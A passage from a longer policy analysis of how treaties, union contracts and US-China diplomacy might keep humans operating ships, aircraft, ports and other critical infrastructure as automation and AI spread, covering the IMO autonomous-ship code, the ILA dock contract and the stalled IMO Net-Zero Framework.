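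The International Transport Workers' Federation and the shipmasters' federation attend IMO meetings as observers. They can speak and submit papers, and have used that access throughout the negotiation, but unlike union delegates at the ILO, they cannot vote. In 2018 the transport workers' federation gave the committee a survey of nearly 900 maritime professionals, in which more than four in five saw automated ships as a threat to seafarers' jobs.

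Companies also have observers, such as One Sea, an association of firms that develop autonomous shipping. It asked for strict timelines so that the mandatory code would arrive promptly, and wanted the trial period to identify barriers to the technology. Some governments shared its worry about barriers. Others argued that meeting the 2030 target should not take priority over the quality of the rules.

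In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026) describes a shift in industry's expectations from fully unmanned ships towards supervised and remotely supported operation. Kei is a vice president of ABS, which checks ships against technical standards. But he counts people ashore as human involvement, so even a ship with nobody on board could fit his description.

### Five years of voluntary rules

The committee agreed in May to an experience-building phase, in which governments and companies would report how the code works in practice, but then ran out of time to design it. According to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), a letter inviting members to the next meeting, the committee will meet from 14 to 18 December 2026. The provisional tasks for its working group include a framework for the phase, a standard reporting form and a specification for the database.

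Japan has already told the committee about trials with four ships and two remote centres, which are meant to prepare for commercial use. Whether such trials help to settle crew sizes will depend on what data governments collect. If they recorded only collisions and equipment failures, they would miss cases where an operator overseeing several ships was too busy to check one of them.

According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, the committee would develop the mandatory code in 2028 and adopt it by 1 July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called this unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept it, and said the 2030 target might need review later. The committee will also delay mandatory training standards for remote operators because it wants to write guidance first,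 during the trial period.

If the timetable holds, voluntary rules will apply for five and a half years. During that time, owners will order ships and build remote centres assuming that one operator can watch a certain number of ships. By 2030, both the owners and the registries that approved this assumption will have money at stake in it. The evidence for a strict limit will improve over those years, but the companies that oppose one will also become better organised. IMO also expects to introduce the mandatory code through a new chapter of SOLAS, whose amendment procedure gives the large registries strong influence.

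### The second pilot

Airline pilots have a firmer rule to defend. Standards from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, require an airline to carry at least the crew that the aircraft's flight manual specifies. For commercial flights at night or on instruments, they allow a single pilot only in small propeller aircraft with at most nine passenger seats. European and American rules for airliners explicitly require at least two pilots.

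Manufacturers, including Airbus, have been working on a way to use fewer pilots on long flights. Airlines add a third or fourth pilot on these routes so that the others can rest. Under what regulators call extended minimum-crew operations, a flight that now needs three pilots could leave with two. They would take off and land together, but each would fly alone for part of the cruise while the other slept. A more distant proposal would have only one pilot on board.

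The European Union Aviation Safety Agency commissioned a group led by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR to study leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. In findings published in 2025, the group concluded that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that this would be as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls in current cockpits. The researchers were concerned that a lone pilot could fall ill or asleep unnoticed, and would have no colleague to catch mistakes. A pilot who has just woken up also needs time to think clearly, and toilet breaks are a problem when the only other pilot is asleep.

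In February 2024, the co-pilot of a Lufthansa flight from Frankfurt to Seville lost consciousness while the captain was out of the cockpit. For about ten minutes, no pilot was in control of the Airbus, which had 205 people on board. The autopilot held the aircraft steady, which supporters of smaller crews could cite in their favour. But the captain, who was awake and just outside the door, had to regain control and divert to Madrid, and under the proposed system he might have been asleep.

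Pilots' organisations, including the international pilots' federation, the European Cockpit Association and the American union ALPA, have campaigned together against the idea under slogans such as "Safety starts with two". They have jobs to protect, so their estimates of the danger deserve some caution, but the European study independently supports them.

European governments took the opposite side at ICAO's assembly in 2022 and asked the agency to prepare for flights with reduced crews. It isn't clear how far ICAO has acted on that request. Even if ICAO changed its standards, an airline running scheduled international flights would need permission from the countries it serves as well as from its own government. A country that insisted on two pilots could refuse a foreign flight with one, much as a port can hold a ship.

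### Limiting automation or setting its terms

The IMO is mostly setting terms for automation. The stated aims of its code include supporting the adoption of new technology and avoiding unintended barriers to it. The requirement for a human master is a real limit, since it rules out a ship for which no person is responsible. But that person can be thousands of kilometres away and may also be responsible for several other ships.

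Aviation regulators are keeping a limit for now, but they justify it by the shortcomings of current cockpits. The history of the flight engineer suggests how such a limit could end. Many airliners once had this third crew member to manage the engines and other systems. Manufacturers automated much of the work, and American pilots fought to keep the position. In 1981 a presidential task force concluded that two people could fly the new jets safely, and the flight engineer gradually disappeared. The task force was probably right about safety, and as with reactor crews, a rule justified only by safety could not keep people in place for any other reason.

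The two forums also started with different rules. Aviation rules specified a crew size, so anyone who wanted a smaller crew had to show that it would be as safe. Shipping rules required only that each ship be crewed "sufficiently", which a flag state could reinterpret as the technology changed. Owners of autonomous ships also have to show that they are as safe as conventional ones, but to a registry that may be competing for their business. A treaty on ports or power grids would be more likely to keep human operators if governments recorded current staffing levels before companies asked to reduce them.

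## Dockworker and transport unions as a coalition

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts, won a contract limiting automation after a three-day strike in October 2024. The ILA now wants unions in other countries to defend similar limits by striking together. If that worked, a company that removed its crews in one port could lose business in many others, even if no government acted.

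### Where the power comes from

Container trade passes through few places. City Journal, which is critical of the union, reports that the ports under ILA control have just over half of US container capacity. Shipping schedules are also hard to protect from a strike. A factory can build up stock beforehand, but a ship that spends three extra days in Newark misses its berth in Savannah, which delays the exports waiting there. Spencer (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, cites an estimate that a one-week ILA strike would cost the American economy nearly $4 billion.

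A carrier can avoid a strike at one port by unloading at the next. But carriers and terminal companies operate in many countries, so unions that acted together across those countries could prevent this.

Suppose a company saves $50 million a year by automating one terminal, and has 20 other terminals that each earn it $1 million a day. A three-week strike at all 20 would cost it $420 million, more than eight years of savings. The same strike at only five terminals would cost about two years of savings, and a one-day strike at all 20 would cost less than five months' worth. The threat of a strike therefore depends on many unions staying out for weeks.

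Strikers lose money too. An experienced ILA docker has earned a base wage of $54 an hour since October 2026, so four 40-hour weeks on strike would cost $8,640. A docker in Savannah would give that up to protect a job in Rotterdam. Each union would do better if the others went on strike while it kept working, which is the free-rider problem from the ten-state example. A port that stayed open might also gain the diverted ships.

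### What the American strike won

The strike closed 36 ports from Maine to Texas and was the ILA's first since 1977, according to Fortune (2024). It ended with a deal on wages, but the two sides left automation for further talks.

On 12 December 2024 President-elect Donald Trump met the union's leaders and took their side. In a statement published by ILA (2024), he wrote that the money saved by automation was "nowhere near the distress, hurt and harm it causes for American Workers". The employers' association, the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), replied that ports needed modern technology to improve safety and capacity, Supply Chain Dive reports. The sides reached agreement in January, and nearly 99 per cent of voting union members approved it, according to Fortune (2025).

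Harold Daggett, the ILA's president, gave Trump some of the credit. We can't separate Trump's influence from the threat of a second strike. His statement blamed foreign companies for squeezing American workers but didn't promise a law, so it is weak evidence of whether he would accept an international limit.

USMX's *Master Contract* runs until 30 September 2030. These are its main rules on technology.

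| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment | Barred, if "devoid of human interaction" |
| Ship-to-shore cranes | No remote operation |
| New yard cranes | Remote operation allowed, but the operator must control vertical and horizontal movement |
| Crew for new yard cranes | At least one operator per crane while the terminal is serving trucks and ships at once; local talks decide the number when it is serving only ships |
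| Clerical work | No automation, artificial intelligence or quantum computing |
| Work that technology allows people to do elsewhere | Must stay in the port area, with ILA workers |

The ban on full automation still allows a terminal with one person at a screen, because such a terminal is not devoid of human interaction. The rule on yard cranes is stronger. In many automated yards one person supervises several cranes, but this contract usually requires an operator for each. It also prevents a company from moving the controls to a cheaper country.

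Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* describes the staffing rule differently, as one added job for every semi-automated crane, including existing ones. In New Jersey, those jobs are in maintenance. The contract text leaves staffing at existing rail-mounted cranes unchanged, so the added jobs may come from local agreements. Either way, a semi-automated crane still needs less labour than a conventional one. The Port of Virginia plans to add 36 semi-automated cranes to its current 116.

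An employer that wants other new technology must notify the union before buying it. If local talks and then a joint committee fail to settle a dispute, it can reach an arbitrator in about six months. The arbitrator's decision is binding, so the union has no veto, although union leaders told members that new technology would need mutual consent, according to FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval*. The lack of a veto helps explain why USMX, the employers' group, could present the same contract in its annual report as a framework for introducing technology.

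Enforcement relies partly on the workers. Selected union clerks get read-only access to the terminal's software and can see who changed what, and the union can demand an audit by someone both sides choose. A terminal that has broken the technology rules pays $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. The fine alone might not deter a company. Operators for ten cranes running around the clock would cost about $4.7 million a year in basic wages, so the company could remove them, pay the fine and still save money. But if it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labour, which would cost the company far more.

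### From Lisbon to a global strike

Daggett wants to extend this success to other countries. On 5 and 6 November 2025, the ILA and the International Dockworkers Council (IDC), a federation of dockers' unions, held an anti-automation conference in Lisbon. The Maritime Executive's *Unions Form Global Alliance to Oppose Port Automation* (2025) reports that hundreds of union representatives came from more than 60 countries, while the ILA counted a thousand people. The attendees unanimously passed a resolution creating a Global Maritime Alliance to coordinate action against automation.

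In his opening speech, Daggett promised that if a company brought job-killing automation to any member's port, "we will target that company with a global three-to-four-week strike" (ILA, 2025). The resolution is a little more cautious. It opposes automation that eliminates jobs or violates rights, and it threatens united action where ports impose such automation without union consent.

No such strike seems to have taken place in the year since, although DP World's plan for automated trucks in Australia was an obvious target.

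The ILA would also have trouble joining such a strike. Its contract forbids strikes until 2030 except in listed cases, such as an employer's refusal to obey certain decisions under the contract. Automation in a foreign port isn't a listed case. Members may still refuse to cross a "bona fide picket line", which the contract doesn't define, so foreign dockers might try picketing an American terminal. Sacked Liverpool dockers did this in Newark in December 1995, and ILA members refused to cross. An employer would probably challenge the tactic in court.

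Dockers held a large international action on 30 October 2026 over arms shipments and the deaths of seafarers in war zones. It covered 113 ports in 22 countries, according to The Straits Times' *Dockworkers strike in Europe and beyond against arms shipments, war deaths* (2026). Automation was a minor part of it. The unions also demanded that automation and AI not eliminate dockers' jobs, according to Common Dreams' *With 'Largest Coordinated Port Action Ever,' Dockworkers in 22 Countries Strike*.

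The number of ports overstates how much work stopped. Yeni Şafak's *Dockworkers strike at 113 ports* (2026) reports a three-hour stoppage at Thessaloniki and a demonstration in Hamburg. Organisers said they would halt 52,000 containers, a figure Reuters could not verify. *Dockworkers Strike on October 30 Against Arms Shipments to Israel*, a blog post by hrnews1 (2026), says no national American union had signed on by the day before. Unions can evidently agree on a date and a cause, but a stoppage of a few hours or a day is much easier to sustain than one of three weeks.

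### Two federations

The International Dockworkers Council (IDC) was founded in 2000 and has more than 85,000 members, according to the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF). The ITF is much older and represents seafarers, lorry drivers, and rail and airline workers as well as dockers. The IDC grew out of the Liverpool dockers' dispute of 1995 to 1998. The dockers' British union never made the strike official, and many of the foreign dockers who supported it thought the ITF had done too little.

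The two bodies now cooperate. The ITF reports that they promised in a joint statement to support each other against attacks on job security, including through automation. The ITF's president, Paddy Crumlin, backed the American strike in 2024 and pointed out that unions in other countries face the same companies. But the ILA and the IDC organised the Lisbon conference, and an alliance without the ITF's full support would lack most of the world's unionised seafarers.

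It would also lack the best existing example of unions enforcing a standard across borders. Since 1948 the ITF has pressed shipowners who use flags of convenience to sign agreements on seafarers' pay and conditions. Its inspectors visit ships in port, and in some countries dockers have refused to handle ships without an agreement. Thousands of ships now have one. This campaign needs much less solidarity than the Lisbon plan, because dockers in one port can delay a ship for a day, and the owner may find it cheaper to sign than to wait.

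A similar campaign could demand that every ship and remote operations centre meet a minimum staffing level. It would be harder to use against an automated port, because dockers elsewhere can't boycott the port directly. They would have to refuse ships that had called there, which would punish carriers that may have no say in how the port operates.

### Where solidarity strikes are illegal

That kind of refusal is often unlawful. In the United States, the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 restricts secondary boycotts, in which a union pressures one company because of a dispute with another. In 1982, the Supreme Court ruled that ILA members had engaged in an illegal secondary boycott by refusing to handle Soviet cargo after the invasion of Afghanistan. Britain also bans secondary action, and Australia restricts it heavily.

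In 2007 the EU's highest court ruled on a dispute between the ITF and Viking Line, a Finnish ferry company that wanted to register a ship in Estonia and employ a cheaper crew. The ITF had asked its affiliates not to negotiate with the company. The court recognised a right to strike, but held that action which hinders a company from moving must protect workers' jobs or conditions and go no further than necessary. A worldwide strike of three to four weeks over one terminal would be hard to justify under that test.

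The Nordic countries are more permissive and allow unions to take solidarity action across borders. After Swedish mechanics went on strike against Tesla in October 2023, dockers in Sweden, Denmark, Norway and Finland refused to handle its cars for the Swedish market. The unions kept this up for a long time, but Tesla brought cars in by road and had still not signed a collective agreement two years later.

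Unions have less leverage in most other critical infrastructure. A strike at a waterworks hurts the city's own residents and puts no pressure on a foreign company. The ILO's supervisory bodies also accept restrictions on strikes in essential services such as water and electricity, but don't generally count dock work as an essential service. Port and shipping workers are therefore the best placed to enforce a limit across borders.

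### The missing Chinese unions

Six of the world's ten busiest container ports are in mainland China, where every legal union must belong to a federation that the Communist Party controls. China removed the right to strike from its constitution in 1982. None of the unions' accounts of Lisbon mentions a Chinese delegation, and China was not on an ITF list of countries taking part in an earlier dockers' action day.

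Foreign unions could target Chinese companies abroad. COSCO, a state-owned shipping group, controls the Greek port of Piraeus, whose dockers joined the October 2026 strike. But strikers would lose wages to defend jobs in Tianjin that no independent Chinese union had asked them to defend. The alliance is more likely to raise the cost of automation in countries with strong unions while China continues to automate, which would strengthen the employers' argument that limits only help competitors.

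### What automation does to jobs and output

Employers say that automation can create dock work. USMX's *How Port Modernization Is Critical to Supporting the Future* (2024) describes a terminal with a capacity of 775,000 containers that nearly doubled its volume after it installed rail-mounted cranes. Its daily workforce rose from about 600 to nearly 1,200. If those figures are right, containers per worker barely changed. The cranes saved land rather than labour, which matters to ports with no room to expand, but the extra trade created the jobs.

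Two 2022 studies of automated terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach reached opposite conclusions. In a study commissioned by the West Coast employers, Michael Nacht and Larry Henry found that paid hours at two automated terminals grew by 31.5 per cent between 2015 and 2021, compared with 13.9 per cent at the ports' other terminals. In research funded by the West Coast dockworkers' union, the Economic Roundtable calculated that automation eliminated 572 full-time jobs a year in 2020 and 2021.

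Both could be right. Suppose a terminal used 100 hours of labour to move 100 containers and, after automating, uses 130 hours to move 200. Its workers have 30 per cent more work, but moving 200 containers at the old rate would have taken 200 hours, so automation has removed 70 hours. If the extra containers came from a conventional terminal next door, dockers there also lost work, which would not show up in a count of hours at the automated terminal.

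S&P Global (2023) cites a broader employers' count of people who did at least an hour's dock work at the two ports, which rose from 7,331 in 2019 to 7,550 in 2022. Employment didn't collapse, but the period includes the pandemic boom in imports, and a person who worked one hour counts the same as one who worked all year.

The evidence on productivity is less favourable to automation than port companies' records suggest. In a 2018 McKinsey survey, people in the industry reported that automation had cut operating costs by 15 to 35 per cent but also reduced productivity by 7 to 15 per cent. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. These results are a few years old, and newer terminals may do better.

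Dennis Daggett, Harold's son and the ILA's executive vice president, argues in the ILA's *Longshoremen Newsletter* (2026) that many comparisons between ports are unfair. A hub that moves containers from ship to ship, unlike Newark, has no queue of lorries at its gate. He also says that nobody has done a comprehensive, independent global study that accounts for lorry congestion, breakdowns and cyber risk. A good study would follow similar terminals before and after some of them automated, and include their neighbours.

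Automation may change dock work slowly at first and then very quickly. City Journal cites the historian Marc Levinson's figures for the arrival of containers in New York. Between the mid-1960s and mid-1970s, dock work fell by 90 per cent in Manhattan and 60 per cent in Brooklyn, but rose by 30 per cent across the river in New Jersey, which had room for container terminals.

### Ports that automated by agreement

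In 1960 the dockworkers' union on the American West Coast accepted labour-saving machinery in return for about $5 million a year for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. According to the Pacific Maritime Association (2025), the employers' group, the union's current contract still forbids it to interfere with employers' right to introduce labour-saving devices, including robotic technology. The union can bargain over who does the remaining work, but it has largely given up the right to block automation.

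Rotterdam's dockers went on strike for 24 hours in January 2016 because they expected new automated terminals to eliminate jobs. They won a job guarantee until 2020, but the terminals stayed automated.

The Maritime Union of New Zealand's *Powerful Global Alliance aims to Halt Job-Killing Port Automation* (2025) says that the union fought and stopped the automation project at Auckland's port. The port company cancelled the project in 2022 after long delays and wrote off about NZ$65 million, so technical trouble and cost were much of the reason it ended.

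The ILA has itself accepted labor-saving changes in return for money. In 1960 an arbitration panel awarded New York dockers a payment on containers that other workers had packed or unpacked away from the pier. The rate ranged from 35 cents a ton on conventional ships to $1 on ships mainly fitted for containers. Dockers still receive container royalties under the current contract. In the 1960s New York's dockers also accepted smaller work gangs in exchange for a guaranteed annual income.

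### Safety or jobs

Union leaders also object to automation on safety grounds. Dennis Daggett says that removing workers makes ports more vulnerable to cyberattacks and leaves nobody to improvise in a crisis. Some rules in the American contract support human control, notably the one requiring a crane operator to control each movement. Seafarers' and pilots' unions make similar arguments in the negotiations over ships and aircraft.

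The agreements are mostly about jobs. According to its formal title, the Lisbon resolution is meant to protect "Employment, Communities and Collective Bargaining". The technology article in the American contract requires training, but it doesn't require a drill to show that a crew could run the terminal without its software. Its ban on automated clerical work applies even where a mistake would endanger nobody.

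A generous job guarantee would therefore probably end much of the unions' support for limits, as payments and guarantees did on the West Coast. It might not satisfy every union, because a guarantee usually covers only current workers. If a port has 1,000 guaranteed dockers and 4 per cent leave each year without being replaced, about 665 remain after ten years and 442 after twenty. A union that wants to survive therefore has reason to demand permanent posts instead. Harold Daggett told the Lisbon conference that he was also fighting for future generations of dockworkers.

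Governments that want people to keep the skill to run a port can't assume that unions will bargain for it. They could link that skill to job protection by requiring regular manual drills and counting the paid hours towards any job guarantee. Dockers would keep more of their work, and employers would pay for a crew that could take over when the software failed.

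## How the leading AI states treat common rules

Dockers' contracts bind employers at particular ports, but a limit covering the United States and China would need both governments' consent. How the two governments have treated other shared rules is better evidence of what they would accept than their many statements about keeping AI under human control. The most useful recent case is an IMO plan to charge ships for their greenhouse gas emissions.

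### How the United States stalled a shipping rule

The plan, called the Net-Zero Framework, would require large ships to meet two clean-fuel standards that tighten every year. A ship that missed only the higher standard would pay a fixed fee into a fund run by the IMO, and a ship that missed both would pay more (Zaritsky and Patrick, *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?*, 2026). The fund would reward the cleanest ships and compensate poorer countries for higher shipping costs.

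American diplomats walked out of the talks in April 2025 and threatened "reciprocal measures" against any country that backed the plan. IMO members approved it anyway by 63 votes to 16, with China in favour.

The threats became more specific before the October meeting that was supposed to adopt the plan. Three US cabinet secretaries said they were considering higher port fees, sanctions and a ban on ships entering American ports, according to S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025). Mcarthur (2025), in *US Rejects UN's Global Carbon Tax Proposal*, adds visa restrictions. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) reports that the United States also privately threatened tariffs. Saudi Arabia then proposed postponing the decision for a year, and the proposal passed.

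| Meeting | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Approve the plan? | 63 for, 16 against |
| October 2025 | Postpone adoption for a year? | 57 for, 49 against, 21 abstentions |
| April–May 2026 | Keep the plan as the basis for talks? (informal count) | 59 for keeping it, 51 for reopening it |
| November–December 2026 | Adopt the plan? | No vote |

The motion to postpone needed 54 votes, so it would have failed if four of its supporters had voted against it. China, India and Panama, which had backed the plan in April, voted for the delay. Japan, Greece and Cyprus abstained.

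It's hard to say how many of these countries changed sides because of the threats. Visa restrictions are unlikely to have frightened China. CIMAC, an engine industry association, reports that 127 delegations voted in October, up from 103 in April, so part of the shift came from countries that hadn't voted the first time. The Maritime Executive suggests that some supporters may also have preferred a delay to a defeat. Adoption would have required two thirds of the votes. Grist's *Trump is trying to kill a carbon tax on global shipping* explains that opponents could have blocked the plan even after adoption, under the same kind of objection rule that gives the large ship registries their influence over SOLAS.

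The plan later regained some support. By the spring meeting of 2026, five states had returned to it and ten had moved from abstaining to supporting it, while only two had moved the other way, according to Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84*. The United States had not withdrawn its threats, but supporting the plan was less risky because no state had to vote on adoption at that meeting.

The planned vote on adopting the IMO Net-Zero Framework did not take place. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that the regular committee extended its meeting into 4 December, the day set aside for the vote, which pushed any adoption into 2027. The day before, Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, reported that governments were likely to reopen the emissions targets and that the rules would probably take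 effect in 2029 instead of 2027.

### A trade club in reverse

Trade clubs penalise states that stay out, but the United States threatened to penalise states that joined. In the ten-state example, nine members of a club got 12 each without the racing state, and a member that left got 8. If the racing state threatened every member with a loss of 5, each would get 7 by staying and would do better to leave, and if the threat worked, the racing state would not have to carry it out.

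A free rider wouldn't normally make such a threat, because it benefits when others keep their operators. If nine states keep them and impose no trade barrier, the racing state gets 18. A barrier that costs it $t$ per member reduces this to $18-9t$, and without any club it gets 0. It is therefore worse off than with no club when

$$18-9t<0,\qquad\text{that is, when } t>2.$$

The racing state joined only when the barrier reached about 2.56. A barrier that high would therefore also make it want to break up the club.

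The IMO plan was a rule of this kind. Ships trading with the United States would have had to pay whether or not Washington agreed, so the United States couldn't have enjoyed the benefits and left the costs to others. A staffing treaty without trade measures would give the United States less to oppose, but would also put less pressure on it to join.

Zaritsky and Patrick argue that the US government objects to the shipping plan mainly because it imposes a tax that the US Treasury neither collects nor spends. Cost doesn't fully explain the opposition, as they cite an estimate of about $15 per American a year by 2030. The US government also wants the rules to count liquefied natural gas, a major American export, as a compliant fuel.

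The United States has since told other delegations that it could accept a deal starting in 2029 if it included no carbon tax, no IMO-run fund and no costs passed on to consumers, according to informal accounts in Ship & Bunker's *US Open to 2029 Start for IMO Emissions Deal* (2026). In an earlier submission, described in Ship & Bunker's *US Calls for Mandatory Phaseout of EU ETS in Formal IMO Submission*, it also demanded an end to regional schemes such as the EU's carbon market, and a rule that would take effect only if members actively approved it. MarineLink's *Global Shipping Carbon Price Deal Unlikely as IMO Deadlock Persists* (2026) reports that the United States proposes voluntary rewards. A treaty on port crews would meet some of these demands.

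| American demand on shipping emissions | Would a port staffing treaty meet it? |
|---|---|
| No fund run by an international body | Yes, unless the treaty paid poorer countries to hire crews |
| No costs passed on to consumers | No, because ports would raise charges to cover wages |
| Voluntary rewards instead of penalties | Only if it relied on subsidies or peer review |
| Active approval before a rule takes effect | Yes for a new convention, no for an ordinary SOLAS amendment |
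| An end to regional schemes | Only if Europe dropped any separate rule of its own |

The demand about consumers would be the hardest to meet. Almost any rule that keeps people in work raises costs for someone, so a government that applied this demand consistently would have to reject almost all such rules.

### What each country does at home

American policy on train crew sizes can change with the president. In 2019, during Trump's first term, the Federal Railroad Administration dropped a proposal to require two-person crews. In April 2024, under President Biden, it adopted a rule requiring at least two people on most trains. Other governments might have assumed the United States would never adopt such a staffing floor.

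The current US administration is mostly moving away from common rules. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes a race for global dominance and directs agencies to look for rules that hold AI back. The plan calls for a larger and more reliable power grid but sets no minimum crew for running it. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The department could, for example, sue a state that required five people to supervise an automated grid dispatcher. The nuclear regulator's new rules already let companies propose their own crew sizes.

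Ports are a partial exception. Trump took the dockers' side against automation in 2024, but the limits they won are in a contract, not in law. In October 2025 Washington announced a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese ship-to-shore cranes, but its main aim was to reduce dependence on China, not to limit automation. It suspended the tariff a month later as part of a trade truce. Washington was willing, at least briefly, to make American ports pay more for cranes to weaken a rival's hold on the industry.

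China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. An energy plan the following month called for at least five specialised AI models to be in wide use by 2027 across industries such as power grids, power generation, coal, oil and gas. China's working-age population has been shrinking for over a decade, which gives the government a reason to automate unrelated to the United States.

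Chinese officials have issued similar advice to CISA and its partners. In a 2024 framework, the national cybersecurity standards committee advises users in critical sectors not to rely completely on AI for decisions, and to be able to switch quickly to manual or traditional methods after an accident. Like the American guidance, the framework allows an older computer program to replace the AI and sets no crew size. But agencies in both countries have independently recognised the need for a fallback, which could be a starting point for a shared rule on drills.

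China might find a staffing rule easier to impose than the United States would. State-owned companies run most of its large ports and its power grid, so Beijing could order them to keep more people on shift without passing a law. It could also cancel the order quietly, and because China has no independent unions to report the change, foreign governments might not find out for some time.

Chinese officials worry about job losses. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised an arbitration ruling that replacing an employee with AI was not in itself a lawful ground for dismissal. The ruling protects a worker from losing a job without proper compensation, but an employer could still automate the post after the worker retired.

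### Summits, a hotline and a voluntary accord

The United States and China take different public positions on international AI rules. In February 2025, China signed a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris that the United States refused to sign. That September, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. In February 2026, the United States was one of two states to vote against the membership of the UN's scientific panel on AI.

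China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and usually votes for international texts on AI. It supported the ILO's platform convention, which the United States opposed. Most of these texts require little of China, so its votes are weak evidence that it would accept a demanding limit. At the IMO, it voted for the carbon plan and then voted to delay it. It later offered its own compromise, which drew broad support in September 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026). China seems more willing than the United States to bargain over a common rule, but it didn't defend the carbon plan when the plan most needed support.

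The two governments have recently begun to discuss AI directly. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges during trade talks in September 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month and agreed on a channel for AI safety. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".

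The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also expected them to alert each other directly to serious incidents. This could help if an AI system attacked both countries' power grids, but neither government has to keep a crew that could restore the power. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

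The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called on both countries to make sure AI always stays under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China had objected. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought such disputes would test the improvement in relations.

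On 29 September Trump also signed a White House accord with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The Associated Press described it as a deal to "self-police" AI development. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It covers AI developers, so a port or power company has no duties under it.

### Human control of weapons

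The clearest commitment to human control concerns nuclear weapons. Although their governments regard each other as rivals, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use these weapons.

The United States and China conceded little when they agreed in Lima that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already declared in 2022 that it would keep a human in the loop for such decisions, and no leader seems eager to give up the power to launch. An accidental launch would also bring retaliation, so each country has its own reason to keep the rule even if the other breaks it. The Lima statement includes no inspections, and a port operator that could save millions by removing its crew would be under much more pressure to break a limit on automation.

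The United States and China have both been less willing to support UN texts. In November 2025 a General Assembly committee voted 115 to 8 for a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. The United States voted against it and China appears to have abstained. Since both had accepted the basic principle a year earlier, they presumably objected to the resolution's wording or to negotiating the issue at the UN.

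The same committee voted 156 to 5 for a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The United States voted against it, after supporting a similar resolution in 2023. China abstained both times. Neither country endorsed a declaration on military AI that 35 states accepted at a summit in Spain in February 2026.

China has called for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but in 2018 it defined them so narrowly that a weapon doesn't count if someone can switch it off. If a staffing rule applied only to systems without a stop button, a grid company could avoid it by installing one. The Pentagon's policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves the Pentagon to decide what is appropriate.

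After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the leaders had reached a broader agreement that humans should be involved in any military decision made by AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He then described the agreement as meaning that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The two versions permit different things. Suppose a general approves an attack at dawn, and 500 drones choose their own targets for the next six hours. The operation satisfies the narrower version because a human was involved in launching it, but nobody was involved in most of the decisions to fire. A port rule with the same ambiguity might allow one manager to start the cranes in the morning and leave them unsupervised.

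### Rivals that will not bind themselves

People who expect no agreement argue that both governments fear losing. If AI determines which country is strongest, neither can safely hold back unless it is certain that the other is doing the same. Bessent made a related argument after Shenzhen, when he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

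Both governments' conduct gives this view considerable support. The United States tightened its chip rules days before a friendly summit and threatened allies over a modest shipping charge. China is setting AI adoption targets in industries that a human-operation rule would cover. The votes on autonomous weapons suggest that neither government wants the UN to decide how much human control is enough.

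But both countries have accepted binding rules in other fields. They belong to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, apply SOLAS to their ships and have ratified the Kigali Amendment. Even on shipping emissions, the United States says it could accept a fuel standard without a tax. These rules either cost little or helped domestic companies. That is a more specific condition for accepting rules than the absence of rivalry.

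Whether states accept a rule also depends heavily on what it covers. Requiring an extra operator in a waterworks wouldn't slow down an AI laboratory, so fear of losing the AI race is a poor reason to refuse such a rule. States would find it much harder to accept a limit on automating chip factories or the power stations that supply data centres. Anyone who treats these systems alike will probably underestimate the chance of an agreement on waterworks and overestimate it on chip factories and those power stations.

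### A shared scare

Others think the two governments will cooperate once they fear the same accident. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests, though both were still trying to win the Cold War. Bessent makes a similar case for the new dialogue, describing it as protection against shared risks and misunderstandings between two countries that will go on competing.

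The AI alert channel and the Lima statement fit this view, as does the declaration that the American, Chinese and Russian leaders issued on 19 November 2026. The National published the declaration in *'Nuclear war cannot be won'* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that the three countries are also due to discuss reducing nuclear risks.

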